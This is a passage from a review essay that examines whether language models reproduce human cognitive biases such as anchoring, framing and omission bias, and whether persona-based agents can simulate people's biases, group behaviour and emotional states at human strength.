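Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which a wheel of fortune stopped at either 10 or 65. Participants first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for participants who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

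Their best-known framing experiment, the Asian Disease problem of 1981, concerns an outbreak expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and only 22% took the certain option. Saving 200 people is the same outcome as letting 400 die. It is reasonable to prefer either the certain option or the gamble, but the preference should be the same in both versions.

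One version alone would show very little, because a person who saves 200 people for certain may simply dislike risk. The evidence is in the difference between the versions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, make this a rule of their benchmark, which presents each item once with the trigger and once without it. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, turns the difference into a score:

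s = k · (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1).

μ_C and μ_T are the average options chosen in the control and treatment versions, n is the number of options, and k is +1 or −1, set so that s is positive when the shift is in the direction expected of people. If a high anchor moves a model's average choice from option 4 to option 6 on an 11-point scale, s is 2/10, or 0.2.

To stand in for people, a model must show biases that shift its choices in the same direction and by a similar amount, and that grow or shrink under the same conditions. The last requirement matters most to researchers who want to test a remedy for a bias on simulated respondents. Even if the model matches people on the original bias, the test is worthless if the remedy works on only one of them.

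### From human errors to correct answers

In early tests, models' answers looked much like people's. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, tested GPT-3 for cognitive biases, partly with 12 classic short scenarios. One was the Linda problem, which describes an outspoken, politically active woman. It asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. The second can't be more likely than the first, but people tend to choose it, and so did GPT-3. GPT-3 answered six of the 12 scenarios correctly, and Binz and Schulz classed all 12 answers as human-like.

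That classification counted an answer as human-like if it was either correct or a common human mistake, so a model that never made a mistake would also have scored 12 out of 12. GPT-3 answered two of the scenarios correctly or nearly correctly, though most people get them wrong. In a separate test with pairs of gambles, it showed three of the six biases that Tversky and Kahneman had found in people, including a framing effect. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found several other human effects in GPT-3, such as priming, but not anchoring.

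Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, tracked one kind of error across successive models. They used 150 problems in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. For example, if a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together and the food processor costs $40 more, the rice cooker costs $80, but the tempting answer is $160. Another 50 questions, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills, contained a false assumption.

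The oldest models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor tempting. The last version of GPT-3 gave the tempting but wrong answer to 86.7% of the reflection problems. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain its errors on the trick questions, at least, because it gave the relevant facts about every one when Hagendorff and Fabi asked directly. The errors largely disappeared in later models. ChatGPT answered 79.5% of all 200 items correctly and GPT-4 answered 97%, a pattern that Hagendorff and Fabi call hyperrational.

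This is progress for a company that wants reliable answers, but a simulated respondent who avoids the usual human mistakes is a bad simulation. Aher and colleagues found the same problem, hyper-accuracy distortion, in questions of fact when they tried to reproduce the wisdom of crowds, in which individual guesses miss widely but their median comes close. In the classic case, from 1907, the median of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was only 9 pounds off, while the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds. With ChatGPT, GPT-4 and one other recent model, the median simulated answer to each of ten general-knowledge questions was exactly right, and the middle half of the answers had no spread. Because most of the simulated people already had the exact answer, the simulations can't show how a crowd corrects individual errors.

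The distortion also appeared outside experiments. When Aher and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old thinking about a trip to the moon, the child in the story divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour and got 3,982 hours, which is correct to the nearest hour.

Hyper-accuracy can also hide other biases. Anchoring works on people who are unsure of the answer, so a model that has memorised the exact percentage may be unaffected by the number on the wheel for that reason alone. The same model could still be anchored when it estimates a figure it hasn't memorised.

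### Forty-five models

The errors persisted elsewhere. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases, using 220 hand-written scenario templates. They filled each template with 25 sets of names and numbers and wrote every resulting scenario at five levels of detail, which produced about 2.8 million responses. The share of responses consistent with the tested bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

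Larger models gave fewer biased answers, up to a point. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of biased answers fell from 57.3% at 0.5 billion parameters to 30.6% at 32 billion, but fell no further at 72 billion. More detailed prompts usually reduced bias too, but the effect depended on the bias. Availability bias, the habit of judging an event likely because an example comes easily to mind, fell from 27.8% of answers with the least detailed prompts to 12.9% with the second most detailed. Overattribution, which means blaming a person's character for behaviour that the situation may explain, rose from 33.3% to 47.7% by the third level of detail, possibly because the extra text drew attention to the person.

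Knipper and colleagues classified each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated, without a control version that lacked the trigger, so these percentages do not measure the same thing as the difference between two versions of a question. In one of their examples, people in a room start laughing as you enter, and you must decide whether this is good, bad or neither. "Good" and "bad" both count as biased, so a model choosing at random would be scored as biased two times out of three. Poor comprehension may therefore explain part of the smallest models' high scores.

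Some of the answers scored as biased are also defensible. Another example introduces an electrician and a therapist, says that one wears overalls and the other dress trousers, and asks which is the therapist. Picking the person in dress trousers is scored as representativeness bias, the habit of judging likelihood by resemblance to a type. But if electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, the clothes are evidence, and the person in dress trousers is the better guess. Representativeness had the highest rate of biased answers of the eight biases. The study is good evidence that models differ greatly in how they handle such scenarios, but it can't show that a model's errors are the same size as people's.

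### Does reasoning reduce bias?

Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive judgement from slow deliberation that can correct it. Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, seem similar to slow deliberation. If the comparison holds, more reasoning should reduce their bias.

Kraishan tested this with 30 vignettes about managerial decisions, five for each of six biases. They come from the 30,000-test benchmark in Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Kraishan tested seven models from four families and, where a model allowed it, varied the thinking budget (the maximum number of tokens the model may use for reasoning) from 0 to 8,192. The models answered each version of a vignette ten times at every setting, for 12,350 calls in total.

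The budget was a poor guide to how much a model reasoned. At the three budgets above zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 437, 575 and 620 tokens on average. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 whatever the budget. DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 used more than 1,000 even when the budget was zero. Kraishan therefore analysed the number of tokens the models actually used.

Reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was 0.031 higher in reasoning models than in matched models or settings without reasoning, with a confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074. The bias also didn't reliably shrink in any model as the model used more tokens. The cleanest comparisons are for Claude and GPT-5.1, because the same model can run with and without reasoning. But GPT-5.1 reasoned very briefly, and the results don't extend beyond about 3,400 tokens. The study's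 models date from 2025, so it doesn't cover the strongest current systems.

The more surprising result concerned direction:

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
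| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |

Only anchoring went in the human direction, shifting answers about 1.6 options towards the anchor on an 11-point scale. Its standardised effect size of 1.89 is very large, but it can't be compared with human effect sizes because it divides the shift by the small spread among model averages. Framing reliably went against the human direction. Escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing project because of what one has already spent), confirmation bias and loss aversion also went against the human direction in all seven models, but with only five vignettes each, these results were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

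All seven models answered the same vignettes, so a peculiarity of those texts or of their scoring key would push every model the same way. The fact that the reversal has the same sign in all seven therefore doesn't support Kraishan's argument that the choice of vignettes is an unlikely cause. No people answered these 30 items, so the "human direction" is the one that theory predicts. Malberg and colleagues had found mostly human-like biases with the same benchmark, and Kraishan can't say whether the newer models, the repeated sampling or the small selection of items explains the difference.

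The largest reversal in the table is for loss aversion, and Kraishan suggests that a decision maker who simply maximises the expected payoff would produce it. But the score assumes that the two versions of a vignette differ only in something irrelevant. If that were true, such a decision maker would choose the same option in both and score zero. So if Kraishan is right, the versions differ in something that matters, and the reversal isn't a bias.

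Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, show how much the size of an effect can depend on format. They tested nine biases from the same benchmark with a neutral user message placed before the question. The measured bias rose in seven of their eight models, by a quarter in the smallest Llama model, and fell in the eighth, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anchoring was among the biases that barely changed, which makes it the most stable candidate for a human-like effect in these studies.

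### A negotiation in which reasoning helped

An earlier study reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models, a seller and a buyer, bargain over 161 items from online classified advertisements. Each model had a target price and a randomly chosen personality. In the anchoring condition, the seller was instructed to open above its target price. In a third condition, the buyer was also told about this tactic.

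The measure was the buyer's utility, which is 1 at the buyer's target price and 0 at the highest price the buyer should accept. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550, the buyer's target was $1,530, and the buyer's highest acceptable price under the scoring rule was $2,244. Without the anchoring instruction, two GPT-4o models settled at $2,150, so the buyer's utility was (2,244 − 2,150) / (2,244 − 1,530), or 0.13. With the instruction, the seller opened at $2,750 and they settled at $2,450, which lowered the buyer's utility by 0.42, to −0.29.

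The average losses were similar, except for one of the reasoning models:

| Buyer | Loss from a high opening offer | Loss when told of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost less both with and without a warning. The other reasoning model, o1, lost less than GPT-4o only when warned. So without a warning, only one of the two supports the claim that reasoning models anchor less.

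The designs differ in ways that could explain the disagreement with Kraishan. Unlike the irrelevant number on the wheel, an opening offer gives the buyer some information about what the seller hopes to get. Resisting it is partly a bargaining skill, and a negotiation of up to 20 messages gives a reasoning model several chances to return to its own target. In one case o1 did this and paid $1,950, where GPT-4o had paid $2,400. In a vignette, the model makes a single choice and has no later chance to correct for the anchor. The training that turned Qwen2.5 into QwQ may also have changed more than the length of its reasoning, whereas Kraishan could turn reasoning on and off in the same Claude model.

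The negotiation study also provides evidence on whether anchoring changes under the same conditions in models as in people. Warned buyers still paid more in all four models that bargained against a copy of themselves, and Takenami and colleagues cite human research in which awareness of an anchor did not remove its effect. In many of the negotiations, buyers who paid more reported greater satisfaction, perhaps because they had talked the seller down from a high price. Human negotiators can also be pleased with a poor deal. The buyer's assigned personality made no measurable difference to anchoring, but studies of people have produced conflicting results on whether personality affects it.

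### Has the model seen the test before?

The classic experiments appear in many textbooks and articles, so a model may repeat a published result instead of making a judgement. Binz and Schulz found signs of this in GPT-3. The first item of the Cognitive Reflection Test asks how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. When Binz and Schulz changed the text so that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, which makes no sense, GPT-3 still gave the famous wrong answer of $0.10.

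Memorization can also hide a bias. Textbooks explain the mistake people make on the Linda problem, so a model that has learned the explanation will answer correctly even if it would make the same mistake on other problems. A model's answer to a famous item is therefore weak evidence about its judgement, whether it is correct or repeats the human error.

Researchers usually guard against memorized answers by writing new test items. Hagendorff and Fabi had assistants who did not know the hypothesis write all 200 of their items, so recitation is unlikely to explain either GPT-3's errors or GPT-4's success. Aher and colleagues wrote a new obedience scenario and new general-knowledge questions. But a new item with an old structure rules out only word-for-word recall. A model that has seen many puzzles in which one thing costs a certain amount more than another may have learned how to solve that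 type.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) applied the remedy to anchoring. It changed the question to cover other groups in the United Nations, such as Asian or French-speaking countries, and replaced the wheel with a spinner or a game. It used the original pair of anchors, 10 and 65, and five new pairs that were also 55 points apart. The original question about African countries was only a check and did not count towards the totals.

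Valencia-Clavijo read the probability that each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%, rather than collecting written estimates. The 101 probabilities were rescaled to sum to 1 and used to calculate the model's average estimate. A model that put half of its probability on 20% and half on 30% would have an average of 25%. The anchoring effect is the average after the high anchor minus the average after the low one. This method detects shifts too small to change the most likely answer. It doesn't detect memorised answers, so only the new questions and anchors guard against them.

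Higher anchors usually raised the estimates in all six models tested, which ranged from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. With the original anchor pair, the median shift was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 in the 1974 experiment. The effect is in the same direction as in people and looks smaller, but the human figure comes from a single question and the models answered five different ones. The models are also old and small, and rescaling hides how often they would have answered with a percentage. The effect also appeared with new questions and new numbers, so memory of the original experiment can't fully explain it.

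### Moral choices

People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which is called omission bias. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with people on moral dilemmas. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models, which either gave advice or played the part of a participant, also favoured inaction, and more strongly than people did.

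Most of the models also tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not show. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? A model that answers "no" to both questions contradicts itself.

Asking both whether to leave and whether to stay separates a preference for inaction from a preference for "no", just as reverse-keyed items separate a trait from a habit of agreeing. Suppose a model answers "no" to 90% of questions about leaving and 70% of questions about staying. Judged on the first kind alone, it would seem to prefer inaction 90% of the time. But "no" to the second kind means acting, so there it prefers inaction only 30% of the time. The average is 60%, a mild preference for inaction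 combined with a strong preference for "no". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements, and they conclude that earlier findings about those judgements can't be upheld.

Cheung and colleagues trace both biases to instruction tuning. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both, but neither the version with only pretraining nor Centaur, the model trained further on human experimental data, had them. Instruction tuning may therefore add errors that people don't make, as well as remove some that they do. A model without it may simulate people better on these dilemmas, though Centaur did poorly when Schröder and colleagues changed a few words in moral scenarios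 to alter their meaning.

### Does the same effect mean the same process?

Even if a language model's anchoring effect were exactly as large as people's, its cause would still be unknown, because several processes would produce a positive anchoring score. Psychologists have proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust too little, or that the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. A language model might shift its estimate simply because a number in the prompt makes similar numbers more probable as the next token, or because it imitates the many anchored human estimates in its training text.

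Researchers can tell such explanations apart by changing the conditions. Hagendorff and Fabi suspected that certain phrases in the reflection problems caused GPT-3's errors by triggering a simpler calculation, much as they do in people. When they removed "more than" from problems like the rice cooker, GPT-3 answered all of them correctly. Removing "doubles" or "triples" from problems about growth raised its accuracy to 98%. The errors therefore depended on the same wording that misleads people, which is stronger evidence of similarity than the error rate. Hagendorff and Fabi think GPT-3 reproduces patterns of language that result from intuition in people, but they don't conclude that it has intuitions itself.

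One of Kraishan's conditions bears on the simplest explanation of anchoring, which is that models only repeat nearby numbers. In this condition, the models were instructed to restate every number in the prompt before answering. If the explanation were right, writing the anchor again should have strengthened anchoring. Instead the score fell slightly on all five anchoring vignettes, by 0.015 on average, although the drop wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.057) and the models restated the other numbers too.

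Huang and colleagues gave two open models pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and one warning against it. In each model's internal activity, they found a direction that separated the two kinds of prompt, with 97.8% accuracy on average. Pushing the activity along this direction cut biased responses by 26% to 32%. The directions in the two models were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01. But separately trained models have no common coordinates, so even identical processes could give a similarity near zero, and the result doesn't establish that each model arrives at the same bias in its own way. These directions may also reflect the difference between "reliable" and "not reliable" in the prompts instead of the bias itself.

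How much the process behind a bias matters depends on the use. A company that wants to know whether an irrelevant number shifts its chatbot's estimates only needs to measure the shift. A researcher who tests a remedy for anchoring on simulated respondents also needs the effect to arise in the model as it does in people, because a remedy acts on whatever produces the effect. In the study by Huang and colleagues, prompts meant to reduce bias sharply lowered the models' preference for the first option in a list but slightly worsened their judgements on a set of biases that included anchoring.

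## Can a role-based agent be given human biases at human strength?

To study how panic buying spreads, a researcher can put a few hundred role-based agents in a simulated town and let them talk. If the agents copy each other a little more readily than people do, the simulated shops sell out when real ones would not. The agents therefore need biases about as strong as people's.

Researchers usually define an agent with a persona prompt, but a phrase such as "a cautious person" doesn't specify how cautious the person is. It could describe someone who refuses one gamble in ten or someone who refuses nine in ten. The degree of caution then depends on the model, and may differ between models given the same prompt.

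In *CoBRA*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) measured how much the result can vary. Their agents included John Lin as a helpful pharmacy shopkeeper, the same man as an economics professor, and an agent with no description. Each agent ran on four models and answered each of 15 scenarios based on the Asian Disease problem ten times. Scores run from −2 to +2, and a positive score means that the agent preferred the positively worded option.

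| Model | Economist | Shopkeeper | No description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The economist's score differed by up to 0.36 between models, whereas no model's score differed by more than 0.33 between descriptions. Liu and colleagues expected from earlier research that the economist would be less susceptible than the shopkeeper, and that the shopkeeper would resemble the default model. Only GPT-4o mini fitted both expectations, but its gap between economist and shopkeeper would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance with 150 answers each.

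The scenarios also differ from the original experiment, in which each group saw one wording and chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Here the agent saw "Will save 200 people" beside "Will result in 400 people dying" and stated which it preferred. The 1981 results don't show how people would answer that question, so there is no human value to calibrate the scale against.

### Turning a bias up or down

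CoBRA replaces the adjective with a number. The researcher asks for, say, a framing effect of 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. The program measures the agent's current bias, adjusts the agent and measures again until the score is close to the request. It covers four biases, with two classic experiments for each:

- deference to authority (Milgram's obedience study and the Stanford prison experiment)
- following the majority (Asch's line judgements and a study of towel reuse in hotels)
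- confirmation bias (Wason's card task and a choice of articles to read)
- framing (the Asian Disease problem and a question about insurance or investment).

Every question has five options, O₁ to O₅, from most to least biased. With n versions of the question, the score is

CBI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (5 − j)·Pᵢ(Oⱼ),

where Pᵢ(Oⱼ) is the probability of option j in version i. An agent that gives the five options 40%, 30%, 20%, 5% and 5% scores 1.6 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 2.95.

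A program can give an agent a bias through the prompt, the model's internal activity or its parameters. The prompt is the simplest and works with any model. It tells the model to pretend that it has, for example, authority bias at level 35% out of 100%. With access to the model's internal activity h, the program can push it along a direction v associated with the bias, as Huang and colleagues did, replacing h with h + λv, where λ sets the strength of the push. A variant pushes harder where the activity already lines up with v. To change the parameters, the program can train one copy of the model on biased answers and another on answers that resist the bias, subtract one copy's parameters from the other's, and add a multiple of the difference to the original model.

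Liu and colleagues tested these methods on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The averages over all eight experiments were:

| Method | Range of bias covered, out of 4 | Rank correlation between setting and bias | Average step between neighbouring settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered prompt | 2.57 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Added direction | 2.10 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Added direction, scaled to context | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
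| Further training | 1.86 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

Prompts that described the levels in words, from "no" to "extreme" bias, covered a range of less than 0.26. So the numbered settings give far more control, although Wason's card task was hard to control by any method. These figures measure how far and how evenly the bias moves, not how close an agent comes to a requested 2.6. With a range of about 2, a given model also can't reach many targets on the scale.

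When the researchers set a bias using one experiment and measured it with the other on the same bias, the four models disagreed 77% less than they did without control or when simply told to have the bias. Settings from the insurance question also kept nearly the same order on the Asian Disease problem, with rank correlations above 0.96 for ten different personas. But those two tests are nearly the same task. Both show a positive and a negative wording side by side and offer the same five answers, so an agent that had only come to prefer positive wording would pass both.

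At each setting, the ten personas' scores were typically within about 5% of one another. Liu and colleagues count this as a success because the control works whoever the agent is meant to be. It also means the persona descriptions had almost no effect on the bias. To simulate a population as varied as a human one, a researcher would have to give each agent its own setting and would need human data to choose those settings.

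The two authority tests are less alike. One measures whether the agent believes a claim, such as that the Earth is flat, because an expert made it. The other puts the agent in charge of prisoners or pupils and measures how strictly it would enforce the rules. Scores on both rose together, which is wider transfer, but people who believe experts aren't necessarily strict with subordinates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the index doesn't identify what has changed inside the model.

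In their most convincing demonstration, an open-ended task, agents read between 0 and 15 gloomy social media posts and then wrote one of their own. Agents with a higher setting for following the majority wrote gloomier posts after reading the same posts. Four agents described instead as having "no", "little", "some" or "much" of this bias showed no stable order in how gloomy their posts were. The demonstration shows that a higher setting produces a stronger bias, but it did not compare the size of the effect with people's.

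### The same conversation for people and agents

That comparison requires giving people and agents the same task. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) did this with 1,648 people, who each talked to a chatbot and then made one choice. Half had a simple conversation, with yes-or-no questions such as whether they liked pop music. The others had to compare musicians whose fees and ratings were described relative to one another, and remember the details of the last one. They reported considerably more mental effort. This kind of cognitive load should make people rely more on intuition and so strengthen some biases.

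Three of the six choice problems tested framing and three tested status quo bias, the preference for what one already has. Seven models received each participant's demographics and conversation and were given the same choice problem. One prompt described the model as "a participant in a research study". In another, it was told to answer as naturally as a person would in everyday life. In the last, it was told to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases" and not to overthink.

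The table below shows effect sizes for GPT-4.1, the model that Pilli and Nallur rate closest to people. Each cell gives the effect after a simple conversation, then after a complex one. The measure is Cohen's h, which compares two proportions and runs from 0 (no difference) to 3.14 (100% in one group and 0% in the other).

| Respondents | Risky choice | Environmental appeal to use public transport | Restaurant distance in miles or minutes |
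|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.21 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.57 | 0.29 → 0.14 |
| "Participant" prompt | 1.77 → 2.45 | 2.22 → 1.98 | 0.65 → 0.24 |
| "Natural" prompt | 1.25 → 2.30 | 2.09 → 1.82 | 0.90 → 0.12 |
| "Biased" prompt | 0.69 → 0.81 | 0.35 → 0.74 | 1.17 → 0.93 |

With the two plainer prompts, the agents were swayed far more easily than people. After a simple conversation, the environmental appeal had almost ten times its human effect. Running the models at temperature zero probably contributed, because a slight preference shared by all the agents in a group then becomes a unanimous choice. The "biased" prompt came closest to human strength on two of the problems but produced much too strong an effect on the third.

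No prompt consistently reproduced the effect of cognitive load. With the plainer prompts, load strengthened the bias in risky choice, as it does in people, but weakened it for the transport appeal. With the "biased" prompt, load increased the bias realistically for transport but hardly at all for risky choice. Pilli and Nallur also correlated the changes in people with the changes in agents across the six problems. Only nine of the 21 combinations of model and prompt had a positive correlation, and none was statistically significant. GPT-5, though newer, did no better, with negative correlations for all three prompts.

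The human results in this comparison are uncertain. Each framing result rests on about 45 people per condition, and the published confidence intervals seem to be about half as wide as they should be. For example, the interval for risky choice after a simple conversation only just includes zero, even though the p-value is 0.39. With correct intervals, neither of the two increases in people's framing effects under cognitive load would be significant on its own, although earlier psychological research also found that load strengthens framing. We can be much more confident that the agents exaggerated the biases than that they mishandled cognitive load.

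Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, report a better match for the 1,100 people who were given the status quo problems. In one problem, participants already teach at one college and have an offer from another. With the two plainer prompts, GPT-4.1 scored perfectly on "precision", which counts only whether a bias is present in both people and agents. The college problem counted as a match even though the reported effect was six times as large in agents (about 2.78) as in people (0.46).

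These effect sizes have a more basic problem. After a simple conversation, 74% of people chose a moderate-risk investment if they already held it, compared with 22% if they held a high-risk one. That is a strong status quo effect, but the paper reports an effect size of 0.09 and concludes there was no bias. The 0.09 comes from comparing the 74% who kept the moderate-risk investment with the 78% who kept the high-risk one. This comparison would give zero even if everybody always kept what they had. The effect sizes for the other two problems fit the same calculation. Unless the published counts are mislabelled, the perfect score comes from comparing numbers that don't measure status quo bias in people, and probably don't in the agents either. The same numbers make up half of the data for the correlations on cognitive load.

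In both papers, the models predicted participants' choices about as well when random text replaced the participants' own replies. The predictions therefore depended mostly on the problem and the structure of the conversation, and hardly at all on what each participant said.

### Traits taken from real people

In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) used data from a paid survey that had measured 21 economic traits in 1,000 Americans, including altruism, patience, attitudes to risk and willingness to punish unfairness. They gave each of 1,000 agents one person's scores, along with that person's age, gender and a few other details.

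The agents then played the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to share 100 coins, and a responder accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low ones. Without traits, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins. With traits, acceptance rose gradually with the size of the offer, as it does in people. Adding traits reduced the Wasserstein distance between the agents' responses and human ones by 24% to 69%, depending on the model, but by only 13% to 23% for proposers.

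A responder's choice is close to what the traits describe, since several concern fairness and punishment, but a proposer has to work out what somebody else will accept. In the tests described earlier, persona prompts likewise changed self-reports much more than behaviour.

Part of the improvement may also have come from variety alone. At temperature zero, agents without a persona tend to answer alike, so acceptance tends to jump from none of them to all of them at some offer. Any set of varied personas would smooth that jump. A comparison with agents given equally varied but irrelevant descriptions would have shown how much the traits themselves contributed. Because the traits and the human game results came from different people, the study can test only the overall distribution.

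### What happens in a group

Even well-adjusted individuals could add up to an unrealistic group, because each agent responds to what the others have written. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, gave agents social roles, put them in chatrooms and compared the conversations with human ones. They tested eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families on five measures:

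- **Roles.** When the models invented the participants, 27% to 62% were professionals, compared with 10% of the world's workers. Farm and elementary workers made up at most 6%, compared with 40%.
- **Similarity of messages.** Consecutive messages were closer in meaning than in human chats, in every model.
- **Persistence of topics.** Words introduced early continued to dominate. If somebody mentioned a park at the start, the others went on about picnics and relaxing there.
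- **Sentiment.** The agents were more positive than people, apart from OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which matched one of the two sets of human chats.
- **Language.** Agents used fewer words of disagreement and negation and more words about thinking and goals. People used more informal, social and emotional language.

Bian and colleagues call the result a "Utopian illusion" and trace it partly to training. Professionals make up about half of the occupation mentions in a large collection of books. In two datasets of rated answers used to train models, the preferred answers were more positive and closer in meaning to the prompt. These are correlations, but they are consistent with the flattering answers that models give on personality questionnaires.

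With the smallest Llama model, the researchers also varied the group size from 2 to 32. The mood became steadily more positive as groups grew beyond about five participants, and the agents' messages became more alike beyond four. This is worrying for anyone simulating a crowd, but the human conversations were all between two online workers, so there are no larger human groups to compare with. The agents also spoke in a fixed order and had nothing to compete for, and people might argue less under those conditions too.

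### Fitting a known effect and predicting an unknown one

Suppose a researcher adjusts a set of agents until the two wordings of the Asian Disease problem produce the same gap as in humans, 50 percentage points. Because the researcher chose the setting that produces this gap, the match is not evidence about people.

A proper test would use one experiment to choose the setting, then keep that setting and predict the size of an effect in a different experiment. Ideally the second experiment's results would be unpublished, so the model couldn't have learned them in training. The prediction would also have to be more accurate than one from unadjusted agents, to show that the adjustment helped.

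None of these studies does all of this. CoBRA's settings carry over to other tasks in the right order, but there is no human effect size to check them against. Kitadai and colleagues come closer, because they took the traits from other tasks and did not tune the agents to the ultimatum game. Their agents clearly improved as responders, though the game may well have been in the models' training data. Pilli and Nallur ask for bias in their "biased" prompt but don't mention mental effort, so the agents had to reproduce the effect of load on their own. They did so on one of the two problems where it mattered.

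*Bias Cascade* (2026) shows that a model can correctly predict how people will behave while the people it simulates behave differently, so its knowledge of human behaviour can't fill the gap. The paper uses 30 social experiments with known human results. When asked directly which way an intervention would change people's behaviour, the best model scored 0.847. When simulated participants went through the same experiments and the researchers calculated the effect from their behaviour, the score was only 0.453. The test covers only the direction of each effect, which is easier to get right than the size.

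*Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) cites more encouraging evidence from large replication studies in which simulated and human effects corresponded closely. It also cites others in which simulations got the size of effects wrong or missed differences between subgroups. Close agreement over many experiments is better evidence than a single tuned result, if the researchers did not adjust the agents to those experiments and the models had not already learned the outcomes.

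Adjusted agents can still help answer conditional questions, such as how far a rumour would travel if people followed the majority to a given degree. Liu and colleagues see their program as a way to generate and probe hypotheses, and recommend that researchers register the settings in advance so that nobody can tune them later to get the desired result. The answer also depends on traits that the setting doesn't change. For example, agents with a realistic tendency to follow the crowd may still be too polite to start the argument that would have stopped the rumour.

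## Does an emotion induction change more than the answers about emotion?

People's choices also depend on their mood. A simulation of panic buying might need frightened shoppers as well as shoppers who follow the majority. Psychologists study the effects of mood by deliberately producing an emotion and measuring what else changes. When researchers do this with language models, the models' answers to questions about emotion change a great deal. There is weaker evidence that their other behaviour changes, and most of it comes from a different kind of experiment.

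### How researchers induce an emotion in people

In a typical emotion induction, participants recall a frightening event, imagine a scene or watch a film clip, while a comparison group does something neutral for the same length of time. Both groups then do the task the researcher is studying. In 2008 the psychologists Marieke de Vries, Rob Holland and Cilia Witteman used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose money in the long run because of their penalties, and the other two pay $50 a card and come out ahead. Happy players improved sharply in the early rounds, while sad players improved more gradually, according to *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiment with language models.

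Researchers usually add a manipulation check, a few questions that test whether the induction changed the participants' mood. If the happy and sad groups report the same mood, comparing their card games can't show what mood does. But the check is open to demand effects, in which participants give the answer they think the researcher expects. Someone who has just spent five minutes describing a car crash can guess how they are supposed to respond to "I am tense". It is much harder to guess how a sad person is supposed to draw cards, so the evidence for an effect of emotion has to come from the task.

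The check is even weaker for a language model. A person can put the description of the crash away and still feel shaken, but a model usually has the description in its prompt when it responds to "I am tense", and that text directly affects the probability of each answer.

### Anxious texts and social bias

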